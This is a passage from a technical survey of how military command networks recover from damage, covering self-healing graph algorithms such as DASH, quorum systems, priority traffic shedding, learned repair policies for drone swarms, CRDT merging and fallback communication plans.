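If no path is left, better routing can't help, and the network needs new links. *Picking up the Pieces* (Saia and Trehan, 2008) proposed a rule for adding them, called DASH. The paper cited the 2007 crash of the Skype network, which lasted about 48 hours and which the company blamed on its self-healing mechanisms.

When a node disappears, DASH connects its former neighbours in a binary tree, in which each node has at most two others directly below it. It fills the tree from top to bottom and left to right, starting with the neighbours that have gained the fewest links in earlier repairs. Those that have gained the most end up at the bottom, where each gets only one new link. That link replaces the one it lost, so its total number of links does not rise.

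Suppose a strike destroys node X, the only connection among six command posts, A to F. None of the posts has gained links before, so DASH can take them in alphabetical order.

| Post | New links | Change after losing the link to X |
|---|---|---|
| A | B, C | +1 |
| B | A, D, E | +2 |
| C | A, F | +1 |
| D | B | 0 |
| E | B | 0 |
| F | C | 0 |

Five new links reconnect all six posts. If the enemy now destroys A, which also had links to two outlying posts, G and H, the repair has to connect B, C, G and H. G and H have gained no links so far, so they go to the top of the new tree. B and C go to the bottom, where each again only replaces the link it lost.

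DASH also tracks which nodes earlier repairs have connected to each other. If several neighbours of a destroyed node belong to the same repaired group, the new tree may need only one of them, which saves links.

Saia and Trehan proved that the surviving nodes stay connected even if an attacker who knows the rule keeps destroying nodes until none are left. They also proved that no node gains more than 2 log₂ n links, where n is the number of nodes at the start. In a network of 1,000 nodes, each node can gain at most 19 links.

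The proof of this limit gives every node a weight of one and passes the weight of a destroyed node to a neighbour, so the total never exceeds n. For each node, it adds the node's own weight to the weight of all the branches that repairs have attached to it, except the heaviest branch. If the node has gained δ links, this sum is at least 2^(δ/2). Since the sum can't be more than n,

2^(δ/2) ≤ n, and therefore δ ≤ 2 log₂ n.

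Saia and Trehan also showed that if a rule links only the lost node's neighbours and limits how many links a node gains per repair, an attacker can force some node's total gain to grow with log n. Another rule of this kind could therefore improve on DASH only by a constant factor.

These guarantees depend on conditions that a battlefield may not meet. The neighbours have to notice the loss and react before the next strike. DASH can handle several losses at once only if the survivors are still close enough together in the network. The model for this family of algorithms in Trehan's *Self-healing systems and virtual structures* (2012) also assumes that messages between the repairing nodes always arrive, and jamming would violate that assumption.

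Above all, the neighbours must be able to link up. This is often easy for computers on the internet, where a new link is only a software connection, but radios have limited range. If six radios stand evenly spaced in a circle around X, each at the limit of its range, every radio can reach only the two beside it, so B can't make the three links that DASH assigns to it. Two units on opposite sides of a ridge may be unable to link at all once they lose the relay on top. The rule then needs a satellite channel or a replacement relay.

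Later algorithms in the same family also limit how much longer paths become. In Trehan's comparison, d is the number of links a node would have had without attacks or repairs.

| Algorithm | Most links per node | Limit on longer paths |
|---|---|---|
| DASH | d + 2 log n | None proved |
| Forgiving Tree | d + 3 | The network's greatest distance grows by a factor of about log Δ, where Δ is the largest number of links at any node |
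| Forgiving Graph | 3d | Any distance grows by a factor of about log n |
| Xheal | κd, where κ is a set parameter | Any distance grows by a factor of about log n |

The Forgiving Graph and Xheal achieve their tighter limits through repairs that may involve nodes log n steps away, which means more coordination just after a strike. Repairs under DASH involve only the lost node's immediate neighbours.

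Hayashi, Tanaka and Matsukubo object in *More Tolerant Reconstructed Networks by Self-Healing against Attacks in Saving Resource* (2022) that a tree breaks apart easily if the enemy attacks again. In the six-post example, losing B would cut off D and E until another repair. Hayashi and colleagues propose joining the neighbours in a ring and then adding links that create further loops. A ring of six posts takes six links instead of five and stays connected after the loss of any one post. A ring that follows the posts' positions also suits the six radios in a circle, because each radio needs to reach only the two beside it. In the paper's simulations on maps of an airline network, an internet network and a power grid, the rebuilt networks could tolerate more damage than the originals, provided that enough of the broken links could be reused or replaced.

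### Quorums and split command posts

After communications are restored, the network still has to settle which copy of the data is correct. Suppose five command posts each hold a copy of the record that assigns guns to targets, and a change takes effect only if a quorum of three accepts it. Jamming then splits the posts into a group of three and a group of two. The group of three can keep changing the record. The other two posts can still talk to each other, use their own sensors and read their last copy, which may soon be out of date, but they can't reassign a gun or claim a new target.

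In return, the two groups can't assign the same gun to different targets, even when a failure detector makes a mistake. The post that was in charge of the record may be in the group of two posts, with its software still running as if it were in charge, but it can't collect the three acceptances it needs.

The number of posts required follows from how quorums overlap. If a group of n nodes has to keep working when f of them have crashed, it must be able to decide with n − f nodes. Any two quorums must also share at least one node, so that every new decision involves a node that has a record of the last one. Two sets of n − f nodes share at least n − 2f, so

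n − 2f ≥ 1, which gives n ≥ 2f + 1.

Byzantine nodes need a larger group because the nodes in the overlap may lie. The overlap must contain at least f + 1 nodes, so that at least one of them is honest:

n − 2f ≥ f + 1, which gives n ≥ 3f + 1.

Surviving two crashes therefore takes five nodes, and surviving two Byzantine nodes takes seven. The second formula applies when message delays have no firm limit, which is a realistic assumption under jamming. Protocols that tolerate Byzantine nodes also send many more messages. In the best-known early design, from 1999, every node sends messages to every other, so doubling the number of nodes roughly quadruples the traffic.

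Five posts can tolerate one Byzantine member only if four of them must accept each change. If the network splits into three and two, neither side has four, so neither can update the record. Protection against a captured post thus makes the network more vulnerable to jamming. An even split can also stop an ordinary majority system. If six posts divide into three and three, neither group has the four it needs.

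Some systems let a surviving majority change the membership. The group of three could vote to remove the other two posts, after which two members would be enough for a decision. The group could then keep making decisions if the enemy destroyed another post, but the two excluded posts couldn't resume making changes on their own and would have to rejoin later.

During a partition, no rule can guarantee both consistency, where every reader gets the latest accepted data, and availability, where every working node answers requests. Gilbert and Lynch proved this in 2002, two years after Eric Brewer conjectured it. Designers can choose which to prioritize for each kind of data. Both groups might keep recording their own vehicles' positions and merge the lists later, but it may be safer for the smaller group to refuse changes to gun assignments.

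### Shedding traffic by priority

Damage may leave the network connected but too slow for all its traffic. Military messages have long carried precedence labels such as "routine" and "flash", and a radio can use them to decide what to send first. Suppose jamming cuts a link from 100 kilobits per second to 30. The table compares cutting all traffic equally with a rule that sends the most important traffic first.

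| Traffic, most important first | Normal (kbit/s) | Equal cut | Priority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire and cease-fire orders | 5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Air-defence warnings | 15 | 4.5 | 15 |
| Unit positions | 20 | 6 | 10 |
| Map images | 30 | 9 | 0 |
| Supply reports | 30 | 9 | 0 |

The priority rule delivers all the fire orders, while the equal cut delivers less than a third of them. Commanders can also read the priority list before a battle and know what they will lose.

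It helps to stop excess traffic before it enters the network, because a message that the network drops halfway has already used capacity. In Baran's design, a station that could normally send 1.5 million bits per second might have to slow to 0.5 million when the whole network was busy. He also suggested putting priority limits in each message, so that some users would get a larger share at such times.

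Strict priority has two common problems. Users may label ordinary messages as urgent, which makes the label useless for sorting traffic. Quotas on the highest label can limit this. Low-priority traffic may also never get through, and an artillery battery whose supply reports go unread for a day may run out of shells. Reserving a small share of capacity for each class can keep that traffic moving.

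### Automatic damage control on the Shadwell

The US Navy has tested local repair rules on a physical network aboard the ex-USS Shadwell, a former landing ship used for full-scale fire and damage experiments. Its researchers automated systems including the fire main, the pipes that carry water for firefighting. A rupture in one section can drain pressure from the rest until someone closes the right valves.

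Sajdak and Skahen report in *Recoverability Effectiveness by In-situ Automation of Distributed System Designs* that crews took more than 20 minutes to isolate fire-main damage in 1998 tests that simulated missile strikes. A crew member's breathing air lasts about 20 to 30 minutes, so the first team had to leave before it had done much to stop the fire from spreading.

Lestina, Bradley and colleagues (2001), in *Development of DC-ARM Reflexive Smart Valve*, describe a valve with its own processor and a pressure sensor on each side. The valve closes after a set delay if the water pressure falls below one limit and the difference between the two sensors' readings rises above another. The delays are set so that the valves farthest from the working pumps close first and those nearest close last. This isolates the break without cutting off water to more of the ship than necessary.

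The valves isolated test ruptures in 15 to 90 seconds, well within the requirement of nine minutes. They correctly stayed open when a pump stopped or another system began to draw water. Each valve relied on its own pressure readings, so the rule could work even after damage had cut the valve's communications. Comparing the flow at different valves could also identify ruptures, but that method needed reliable communications between them.

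Williams, Farley and colleagues (2003) concluded in *DC-ARM Final Demonstration Report* that a modern destroyer could reduce its damage-control crew from 105 people to 45. That reduction can't be credited to the fixed rules alone, because the final demonstrations combined automatic systems with changes to the crew's organisation and procedures. A burst pipe is easier to recognise than most network faults, because the pressure drops at once and no enemy is forging the readings.

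### Damage that nobody foresaw

The main objection to fixed rules is that they cover only the damage engineers foresaw. This would be decisive if engineers had to write a separate procedure for every possible loss, because a 40-node network can lose four nodes in 91,390 ways, before counting jammed links or captured machines.

Good rules avoid this by covering whole classes of damage. Hot-potato routing uses the same few instructions whichever stations disappear. DASH's proof covers every order in which an attacker might destroy nodes one by one, including orders that nobody has tested. A five-member quorum tolerates the loss of any two members. Few other repair methods offer guarantees this broad.

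Someone still has to foresee the class of failure that a fixed rule must handle. Baran's routing rule covers destroyed stations and busy links, but a captured station could break it by resetting the handover numbers on every message it passes on. It would then appear close to every other station and attract their traffic. Baran expected spies inside the system and devoted a separate volume to security, because the routing rule alone could not deal with them. The collapses of the ARPANET in 1980 and AT&T's telephone network in 1990 also involved automatic rules that spread faults in ways their designers had not expected.

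A fixed rule may find a workable repair but miss a much better one. There are about 60 million ways to assign ten services to six surviving vehicles. A simple rule might give the most important service to the vehicle with the most free memory, even if that vehicle is about to drive out of radio range. Engineers can add conditions for movement, battery charge, jamming and the commander's plans, but with each addition the rules interact in more ways and become less simple and harder to test.

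## The case for learned reconfiguration

Engineers can train software to weigh movement, battery charge, jamming and the commander's plans together, instead of writing separate conditions for each. Supporters of this approach can accept that a good fixed rule reconnects a network after many kinds of damage, but they argue that the best repair depends on the mission as well as the damage. A link to a supply depot may matter little during an air raid and a great deal the next night. Nobody can write down the right repair for every combination of damage and mission, but a simulator can produce millions of examples, and a learning algorithm may find patterns in them that also hold in new cases.

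### What MINC set out to replace

DARPA, the US Defense Department's agency for advanced research, has made the fullest military case for this view. When it announced its Mission-Integrated Network Control (MINC) programme, DARPA (2021) complained that people configured military networks by hand, one at a time, with fixed settings. It said this made the networks prone to error, hard to expand and poorly connected to each other. MINC was meant to produce software that configures many networks together and keeps adjusting them as the mission and the damage change.

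According to DARPA's *MINC* page, the programme has three parts. The first is an "always-on" overlay that gives the software access to whatever communications, computing and storage are available. The second sets up paths across the different networks, and the third works out which information flows are critical to the mission.

In an interview with Federal News Network, programme manager Mary Schurgot compared the third part to intent-based networking, in which a company states a business goal and software finds the network settings that serve it. MINC would start from a mission objective instead. For an air-defence mission, for example, the software might prioritise the path from a radar to a missile battery. A fixed precedence label can't do this, because it ranks a message the same way whatever the unit is doing. DARPA's public descriptions don't include a formula for MINC's ranking.

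Sometimes no path exists for the software to choose. Schurgot said that MINC could then recommend that an operator move a radio or other communications asset to a particular place. The software would change settings itself, but people would make any physical moves. Schurgot also described a forecasting component, which could allow MINC to give such advice before a link breaks.

DARPA's *MINC Program Aims to Enable Critical Data Flow Even in Contested Environments* (2022) named three teams, led by CACI, BAE Systems and Peraton Labs. DARPA planned a first demonstration in a military laboratory and a second combining real equipment, people in simulators and simulated forces. BAE Systems' contract alone was worth $24.94 million, according to Shephard Media's *DARPA picks another MINC partner*. In October 2024, BAE Systems (2024) announced a further $6 million for the second phase.

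None of these announcements includes a measured result, such as the share of urgent messages that got through under jamming. They also don't specify how much of the software learns from data and how much follows hand-written algorithms. MINC makes a clear case for mission-driven repair, but evidence that learned policies can do it must come from other sources.

### A six-node example

Suppose jamming breaks up a six-node network. The headquarters, a relay vehicle and a missile battery can still reach each other, but a supply depot, an infantry company and a radar are each cut off from every other node. The relay has one spare directional antenna, so it can restore one link.

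A simple rule would restore the nearest link, because short links tend to lose fewer messages. A mission-weighted policy compares the traffic that each link would deliver:

value = messages per minute × share delivered × importance of each message

| Node to reconnect | Distance | Messages per minute | Share delivered | Value in air defence (importance) | Value in resupply (importance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
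| Supply depot | 3 km | 30 | 95% | 28.5 (1) | 114 (4) |
| Infantry company | 6 km | 12 | 90% | 32.4 (3) | 32.4 (3) |
| Radar | 9 km | 6 | 70% | 84 (20) | 21 (5) |

During an air attack, the policy points the antenna at the radar, although that link is the longest and carries the fewest messages. Overnight, when the aircraft have gone and the unit needs ammunition, the policy points it at the depot. The nearest-link rule selects the depot both times. The two repairs score the same on Baran's measure of survivability, because each leaves four of the six nodes in the largest connected group.

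The result depends on the importance people assign to each message. If they gave air warnings an importance of 6 instead of 20, the radar link would be worth only 25.2, and the policy would reconnect the infantry company during an air attack.

This example doesn't need learning, because a short program could fill in the table and pick the highest value. Learning becomes more attractive when there are thousands of possible repairs, nobody knows the delivery rates in advance, and each repair changes which others are possible later.

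### How a repair policy learns

Reinforcement learning is a method in which software improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical score called the reward. For network repair, the state is what the software knows about the damaged network, such as which nodes answer, which links work and what traffic is waiting. An action is one change, such as re-pointing a link or moving a service to another server. The reward can be the mission-weighted traffic that the network delivers in the next minute. Training then runs in a simulator:

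1. The simulator builds a network, gives it a mission and destroys some of its nodes.
2. The policy receives the state and picks an action, largely at random in the early stages.
3. The simulator calculates what happens to the traffic and returns the reward.
4. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions with good results become more likely.
5. After a set number of actions, the simulator starts again with new damage.

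Some repairs make things worse before they help, so the algorithm has to look beyond the next reward. It usually adds up future rewards and gives later ones less weight:

total = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward in the first minute, r₂ the reward in the second, and γ a number between 0 and 1. Suppose moving a map service takes it offline for a minute, after which it works twice as well. Over three minutes, the rewards are 0, 20 and 20 if the service moves, and 10, 10 and 10 if it stays. With γ = 0.9, moving scores 0 + 18 + 16.2 = 34.2, and staying scores 10 + 9 + 8.1 = 27.1. A policy chosen to maximize only the first minute's reward would leave the service where it is.

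In a common version called Q-learning, the software keeps an estimate of this total for each action in each state. After trying an action, it moves the estimate part of the way towards what it has just learned:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best estimate in the next state − old estimate)

If the old estimate for moving the service was 20, the reward is 0, the best estimate in the next state is 38 and α is 0.1, the new estimate is 20 + 0.1 × (34.2 − 20) = 21.4. Many such trials bring the estimate close to 34.2. A large command network has too many states for a table of estimates, so a neural network calculates the estimates instead.

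*Dynamic Network Reconfiguration for Entropy Maximization using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Doorman, Darvariu and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to moving links. It divided each move into three choices: a node, a new neighbour for it, and an old neighbour for it to drop. In a 40-node network, making all three choices at once means comparing up to 59,280 combinations, while each separate choice has at most 40 options. The policy was rewarded only after the last move, in proportion to the overall improvement, and penalised if the network ended up in pieces. It could therefore learn sequences that briefly split the network on the way to a better layout. The aim was to confuse an intruder who had an old map of the network, but the same set-up would suit repair if the reward measured delivered traffic.

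### One policy for networks of different sizes

An ordinary neural network takes a fixed number of inputs. A table of the links among 20 nodes has 400 entries, and a table for 21 nodes has 441, so a policy trained on the first can't take the second as input. This is a serious problem for repair, because every loss or reinforcement changes the number of nodes.

A graph neural network avoids it by running the same small calculation at every node. In the version that Doorman and colleagues used, each node has a summary, μ, which the software updates in rounds:

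new μ = ReLU(θ₁ × x + θ₂ × sum of the neighbours' μ)

In this formula, x describes the node itself, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training sets the weights θ₁ and θ₂. Real summaries are lists of numbers, but this example uses single numbers. When θ₁ is 1 and θ₂ is 0.5, a relay with x = 4 and two neighbours with summaries of 2 and 6 gets a new summary of 4 + 0.5 × 8 = 8. If a strike destroys the second neighbour, the same formula gives 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 5. The weights stay the same for any number of neighbours. Each further round brings in information from one link farther away.

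*An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* (2025) trained such a policy for cyber defence on one simulated network and tested it on others with different numbers of user machines. The policy's median rewards were comparable to those of policies trained separately for each network. All the networks had the same subnetwork structure, so the experiment tested changes in size more than changes in layout.

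A policy that can run on a larger network than it was trained on may still make poor decisions there. If nodes in the larger network have more neighbours, the sums in the formula can reach values that never occurred in training. Larger networks also have many more possible states. *Achieving Network Resilience through Graph Neural Network-enabled Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists scale among the main unsolved problems for this combination of methods.

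### Reconnecting a drone swarm

Some of the most detailed tests of learned repair use drone swarms. Each drone relays messages for others within radio range, so losing many at once can split the swarm into disconnected groups. The survivors repair the network by flying to new positions.

In *Zero-Shot Scalable Resilience in UAV Swarms*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy called PhyGAIL on simulated swarms of 20 drones and tested it, without further training, on swarms of up to 500. The drones had a radio range of 120 metres and a top speed of 10 metres per second. The simulator destroyed 5% to 95% of the drones at once, with 50 test cases for each combination of swarm size and damage.

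Every tenth of a second, each surviving drone ran its own copy of the policy to choose its speed and direction. The policy's inputs included the positions and speeds of up to eight working neighbours, the last positions of up to three destroyed ones, and a meeting point that the whole swarm had agreed on before the damage. Limiting the number of neighbours kept the sums in the graph neural network within the range seen in training. The network also calculated separately how strongly each neighbour should attract or repel the drone, because the groups had to come together without drones colliding.

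The policy received a large reward when the swarm reconnected, with a bonus for speed. It lost points for wasted time, for flying drones too close together and for any groups still separate when time ran out. Because the swarm reconnects only after a long series of moves, the researchers also ran several existing methods on simulated cases, kept the fastest successful flight for each case as an example, and gave the policy a small extra reward for imitating these flights.

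The table gives the averages for swarms of 100, 200 and 500 drones. The simulator counted a collision whenever two drones came within 10 metres of each other.

| Method | How it chooses moves | Swarms reconnected | Average time | Collisions per drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhyGAIL | Learned policy, local information | 100% | 20.1 s | 0.16 |
| Center-fly | Fixed rule: fly to the meeting point | 99.8% | 28.9 s | 1.17 |
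| DEMD | Graph network, map of whole swarm | 99.0% | 26.6 s | 0.96 |
| GDR-TS | Learned policy, map of whole swarm | 97.5% | 36.5 s | 0.93 |
| CR-MGC | Graph network, map of whole swarm | 94.9% | 33.8 s | 0.77 |
| CR-MA | Learned policy with hand-written forces | 60.6% | 49.4 s | 0.33 |
| SIDR | Fixed rules | 47.2% | 49.4 s | 0.13 |
| HERO | Fixed rules | 27.6% | 67.6 s | 0.81 |

The simplest rule reconnected almost as many swarms as PhyGAIL, but PhyGAIL took 30% less time and had about a seventh as many collisions. Learning did not guarantee success, since CR-MA, another learned method, failed in about four cases out of ten. When damage was extremely heavy, DEMD was sometimes slightly faster than PhyGAIL, probably because a map of the whole swarm helps it find short routes between distant groups.

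PhyGAIL still worked well with inaccurate data. With position errors that had a standard deviation of 10 metres, it reconnected 99.8% of the swarms, and the average time rose from 17.9 to 21.3 seconds. Removing the meeting point from its inputs had a much larger effect, and that version reconnected only 36% of swarms of 500. A version without the positions of destroyed neighbours reconnected 57% of swarms that size. Without any reward for speed, the success rate fell to 33%.

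The increase from 20 drones to 500 is a smaller change than it sounds because the researchers enlarged the area along with the swarm. The density stayed between about 180 and 200 drones per square kilometre, so each drone started with roughly as many neighbours as in training. The simulation was also flat, with no jamming or second strike, and all links worked in both directions.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Damage-Aware Graph Learning for Resilient UAV Swarm Networks*, had earlier achieved a larger gain by giving the software more information. Their method, ML-DAGL, uses a graph neural network, without reinforcement learning, to calculate a target position for every surviving drone, and it refines the plan for each new case. It uses only the links between surviving and destroyed drones, so the survivors tend to fill nearby gaps instead of crowding towards the largest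 group. When 100 of 200 drones were lost, it cut average recovery time by 75.4%, or about 16 seconds, compared with DEMD and CR-MGC. It reconnected every test swarm, even when 190 of the 200 drones were lost.

ML-DAGL assumes that a satellite collects every drone's position and broadcasts the full map, which an enemy could prevent by jamming. The 2026 comparison did not include ML-DAGL, so PhyGAIL's lead in that table is only over older methods.

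Jiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Preserving Self-Healing in Partially Observable 3D UAV Swarm Networks*, try to do without such a map. Each surviving drone that loses a neighbour reports the neighbour's identification number to a ground station. The station looks up the lost drone's other neighbours on its old map and counts any that have sent no report as destroyed too. It then checks the neighbours of those drones in the same way, working inwards from the edge of the damage. A graph network uses the result to plan movements that reconnect the swarm without bunching it together. Jiao and colleagues report effective recovery in 8,000 simulated cases, compared with six other methods.

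This inference works only if all the survivors' reports get through. If jamming blocks the report of one drone at the edge of the damage, the station counts that drone as destroyed and checks its neighbours next. Those farther from the damage have lost no neighbours and so have sent no reports, so the station counts them as destroyed too. One missing report could lead it to count a large part of a healthy swarm as destroyed.

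All three projects reward reconnection, short flights or good spacing, and none measures whether urgent messages arrive. They give fairly good evidence that learned methods can improve on simple rules across many patterns of simulated damage, but they don't test the argument's other claim, that a learned policy will choose the repair that best suits the mission.

### Optimisers and readable formulas

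Software can also rank repairs by mission without learning. An optimiser takes a written description of the network and its goals and searches for the best arrangement. *MON Mission optimized overlay networks* (2019) describes one that directs traffic to maximise its total value to the mission. In the paper's tests, the optimiser's results stayed close to the best possible even when it had only imprecise information about the network and traffic demand.

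*Constraint-Based Allocation of Cloud Resources to Maximize Mission Effectiveness* applies a similar idea to computing and accounts for possible equipment failure. Its method can give a task more resources than the task needs, which raises the chance of success. For example, if each of two servers has an 80% chance of surviving and one strike can't destroy both, running the task on both gives a 96% chance that at least one survives. The paper describes this work as preliminary.

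The best solution an optimiser finds may even be to leave the network split for a while. Dang and Xie (2026), in *Generalizing UxV Network Control Optimization with Disruption Tolerant Networking*, argue that earlier control systems for unmanned vehicles were less useful because they always kept the network connected. With disruption-tolerant networking, nodes store messages until a link becomes available, so a scout vehicle could leave radio range and deliver its images when it returns. The policies in the drone experiments would lose points for this because every split is scored as a failure.

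An optimiser has to search again after each new loss, and an exact search can take too long in a large network. A learned policy does most of this computation in advance. PhyGAIL, one such policy, takes up only 2.78 megabytes, so a small drone can carry it.

Researchers can measure how much accuracy this shortcut loses when an exact answer is available. *Approximate Dynamic Programming for Link Reconfiguration to Reduce Malicious Input Controllability* (2026) compared a policy that learned from samples with an exact calculation of which links to change to limit an attacker's influence. The two agreed in every case on a 20-node network and in 82% of cases on a 100-node network. Some disagreements were harmless because several links were almost equally good choices. Others came from situations that had rarely appeared in the samples, which is more worrying for a network in battle.

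Engineers can also limit learning to one part of the problem. *Learning-aided Bigraph Matching Approach to Multi-Crew Restoration of Damaged Power Networks* (2025) uses a graph neural network to score how well each repair crew suits each damaged site, and a conventional matching algorithm then assigns the crews. People can inspect the matching algorithm and add fixed limits to it, but the scores remain hard to explain. The method works for one pair of power and road networks, and applying it to others would take more computing.

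A further option is to turn a trained policy into a formula that people can read. Zheng, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing network resilience theories with symbolized reinforcement learning*, first trained a policy to make networks collapse by removing as few nodes as possible. They then identified the few inputs that most influenced its choices and ran a search for short formulas that reproduced them. Human experts picked the most plausible candidate:

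importance of a node = d × s

Here d is the number of links the node has, or their total strength, and s is its level of activity. A node with ten links and an activity of 0.2 scores 2, while one with four links and an activity of 0.9 scores 3.6. A busy node can therefore matter more than a better-connected one. On networks of interacting genes, attacks guided by existing methods had to remove 56% more nodes on average to cause a collapse than attacks guided by this formula. Zheng and colleagues found that protecting the three highest-scoring nodes could more than triple a network's resilience.

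The formula identifies nodes to protect but doesn't plan repairs, and its main tests were on biological networks. To use it in a command network, engineers would first have to decide what counts as activity, perhaps the mission-weighted traffic through each node. They might then combine learning with rules by training a policy on simulated damage, extracting a formula from it, checking the formula and deploying it. If the network runs the original policy instead, checking the formula gives only limited assurance about the policy, because the two may disagree in unusual cases. The policy would need a separate safeguard, such as runtime assurance, in which a simple monitor takes over when the policy is about to leave safe limits.

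## The case for units that keep working when cut off

A jammer can block every communication path between a company and its headquarters, and neither a routing rule nor a trained policy can then reconnect them. Some designers therefore propose giving each unit the data, software and authority to carry on alone, and having it exchange what it has learned whenever a link returns.

*Mitigation Strategies for Communications Network Discontinuity for C2 in Tactical Environments* (Chan, Santry and Hawkins, 2025) sets out how command might continue when communications break. The three work for a US Army laboratory, a British defence laboratory and the Army office that runs NGC2. They trace breaks to enemy action, the environment, technical faults and policy, such as rules on sharing information that can stop two partners from communicating directly. Some breaks are deliberate, as when a unit goes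 silent to hide or a drone flies behind a mountain.

Chan and colleagues also distinguish reversible from irreversible damage. A radio may escape temporary jamming by changing frequency, but a destroyed relay must be replaced or bypassed. They suggest that when a break will be short, a unit may do best to work disconnected until it ends. It may also be possible to restore command without fully restoring the network, because a brigade can still direct a battalion by text after losing the video link. They propose four test cases, starting with a platoon's request for artillery fire, but report no results.

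### Messages that wait for a link

Ordinary internet traffic needs a complete path from sender to receiver while the message is travelling. Store-and-forward networking, the method behind disruption-tolerant networks, removes that requirement. Suppose a company can reach a drone from 10:00 to 10:05, and the drone comes within range of the battalion at 10:20. The drone can store the company's report and deliver it then, even though the company and the battalion never have a complete path between them.

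A sender can make a message more likely to arrive by giving copies to several carriers. If three vehicles each have an independent 40% chance of reaching the battalion in time, there is a 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, chance that at least one will. The copies take up storage and radio time, and the battalion has to discard duplicates. Messages also need an expiry time, so that an order to attack at dawn doesn't arrive at noon. The Bundle Protocol, a public standard that grew out of research on communicating with spacecraft, gives every message a creation time and a lifetime, after which nodes delete it.

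When a link returns, it may not stay up long enough to clear the backlog. If 40 vehicles each store a 100-byte position report every 30 seconds for an hour, the backlog is 480 kilobytes. A link of 30 kilobits per second that lasts two minutes can carry only 450 kilobytes. Sending just the latest position of each vehicle takes about one second. Chan and colleagues call for a policy that sends crucial data first in case the link drops again. They also want timestamps on the data, because reports in the wrong order could show a vehicle moving in the wrong direction.

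### Two posts, one list of vehicles

Sending the missing messages isn't enough if both sides have changed the same record. A conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT) is a data structure with built-in rules for merging such changes. *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* (Preguiça, Baquero and Shapiro, 2018) defines it as one where any copy can change without coordinating with the others, and copies that have received the same updates end up identical. One way to achieve this is a merge whose result doesn't depend on the order or number of exchanges, such as combining two sets or taking the larger of two numbers. Such merges suit store-and-forward networks, where data may arrive late or twice.

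Suppose two command posts, North and South, share a list of enemy vehicles V1, V2 and V3. Jamming cuts the link between the posts from 10:00 to 10:40, and both keep editing the list.

| North's edit | South's edit | After merging |
|---|---|---|
| Adds V4 | Adds V5 | The list contains both |
| Deletes V2 as destroyed | Sees V2 moving and enters it again | "Add-wins" keeps V2, "remove-wins" deletes it |
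| Puts V1 at the bridge at 10:12 | Puts V1 in the village at 10:25 | "Last-writer-wins" keeps the village, a "multi-value" record keeps both |
| Records three missiles fired | Records two missiles fired | Five fired |
| Assigns the last missile to V1 | Assigns the last missile to V3 | No merge is safe |

The additions merge without trouble, and the two lists become identical. They may still be wrong, because V4 and V5 could be one tank that the posts saw from different sides.

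An add-wins set gives each entry a hidden tag. North's deletion of V2 removes only the tag North knows about, so V2 stays on the list under the different tag from South's new entry. This is usually safer for enemy tanks, because a wrongly listed tank wastes attention, while a missing one may get people killed. For a list of targets cleared for attack, remove-wins is safer. If one post withdraws clearance because civilians have arrived, a concurrent approval by the other post shouldn't restore it.

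The position shown for V1 depends on the posts' clocks. If South's clock is 15 minutes slow, South stamps its 10:25 report as 10:10, and both posts end up showing V1 at the bridge. A multi-value record avoids this error by showing both positions until someone enters a new one. The missile counts need another rule, because every post's shots must be counted. Balegas, Serra and colleagues (2015) point out in *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* that last-writer-wins would lose some updates to a counter.

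The conflict in the final row can't be left for a merge to resolve. Software could make both lists agree by keeping South's assignment, which came later, but the launcher may already have fired at V1 on North's order, while South sent infantry forward expecting the missile to hit V3. Preguiça and colleagues give the example of an auction, where separate sites can collect bids on their own but need global agreement to pick a single winner. A quorum would prevent the double assignment, but with only two posts, neither could fire until the link returned.

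### Dividing the stock before the break

The posts can avoid this conflict if they divide the right to use the missiles while they are still in contact. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) describes such exclusive allocation in advance as the classical answer for a shared resource that one side can use up. The Bounded Counter that Balegas and colleagues designed does this with a simple account for each copy:

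rights left = rights created + rights received − rights handed over − rights used

Suppose there are 12 missiles and the commander wants to keep two in reserve. North starts with the other ten rights and hands four to South. After the break, North assigns five missiles and South assigns four:

North: 10 + 0 − 4 − 5 = 1

South: 0 + 4 − 0 − 4 = 0

The software lets North, but not South, assign one more missile, so the reserve is safe even though neither post has information about what the other is doing. Only North can use or hand over its own rights, so its record of how many it has used or handed over is always complete. North may not yet have a record of rights that South has sent it, but that can only make its count of remaining rights too low.

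A post can also give the other post its spare rights before they are needed. *Just-Right Consistency* (2018) illustrates this with pharmacies that share a health budget. A pharmacy has to contact the others only when its own share is too small.

Stock divided between posts in advance may end up in the wrong place. South may be the only post that can see an approaching tank while North holds the last right to fire. If a strike destroys North, no other post can use that right until someone confirms that North can't still be using it, which failure detectors can't always do. If there is only one missile, a commander has to choose which post controls it before the link fails.

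CRDTs have two other limits that matter for a large force. Preguiça and colleagues warn that the extra records CRDTs keep about earlier edits can become a problem beyond a few hundred copies. Ordinary merge rules are also designed for honest participants, so a captured post could enter vehicles that don't exist, and the false entries would spread to every copy.

### Fallback channels and orders that explain their purpose

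Many units prepare for lost links with a PACE plan, which lists primary, alternate, contingency and emergency means of communication. When one becomes unusable, the unit moves to the next. A battalion's plan might look like this:

| Step | Means | What it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | Broadband radio mesh | Live map, video and voice |
| Alternate | Satellite terminal | Positions, text and voice |
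| Contingency | High-frequency radio | Short formatted messages |
| Emergency | Courier or signal flare | A written order or one agreed signal |

Both ends have to switch together. If jamming blocks only the battalion's transmissions, the brigade hears nothing and may switch to satellite, while the battalion still hears the brigade and stays on the mesh. Under a better rule, each side that goes 15 minutes without an acknowledgement moves to the next means at the next quarter hour. In this case neither side gets acknowledgements, so both switch. The plan also needs a way to alert users, because soldiers often don't realise that their radios are impaired, according to Chan and colleagues. The four means may also all fail at once if they share one generator.

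Chan and colleagues add options that don't require a new channel. A platoon that can't reach its commander could report its position to another unit with a better link and the authority to receive the report. During radio silence, software could use the platoon's last known position and likely movements to estimate where it is.

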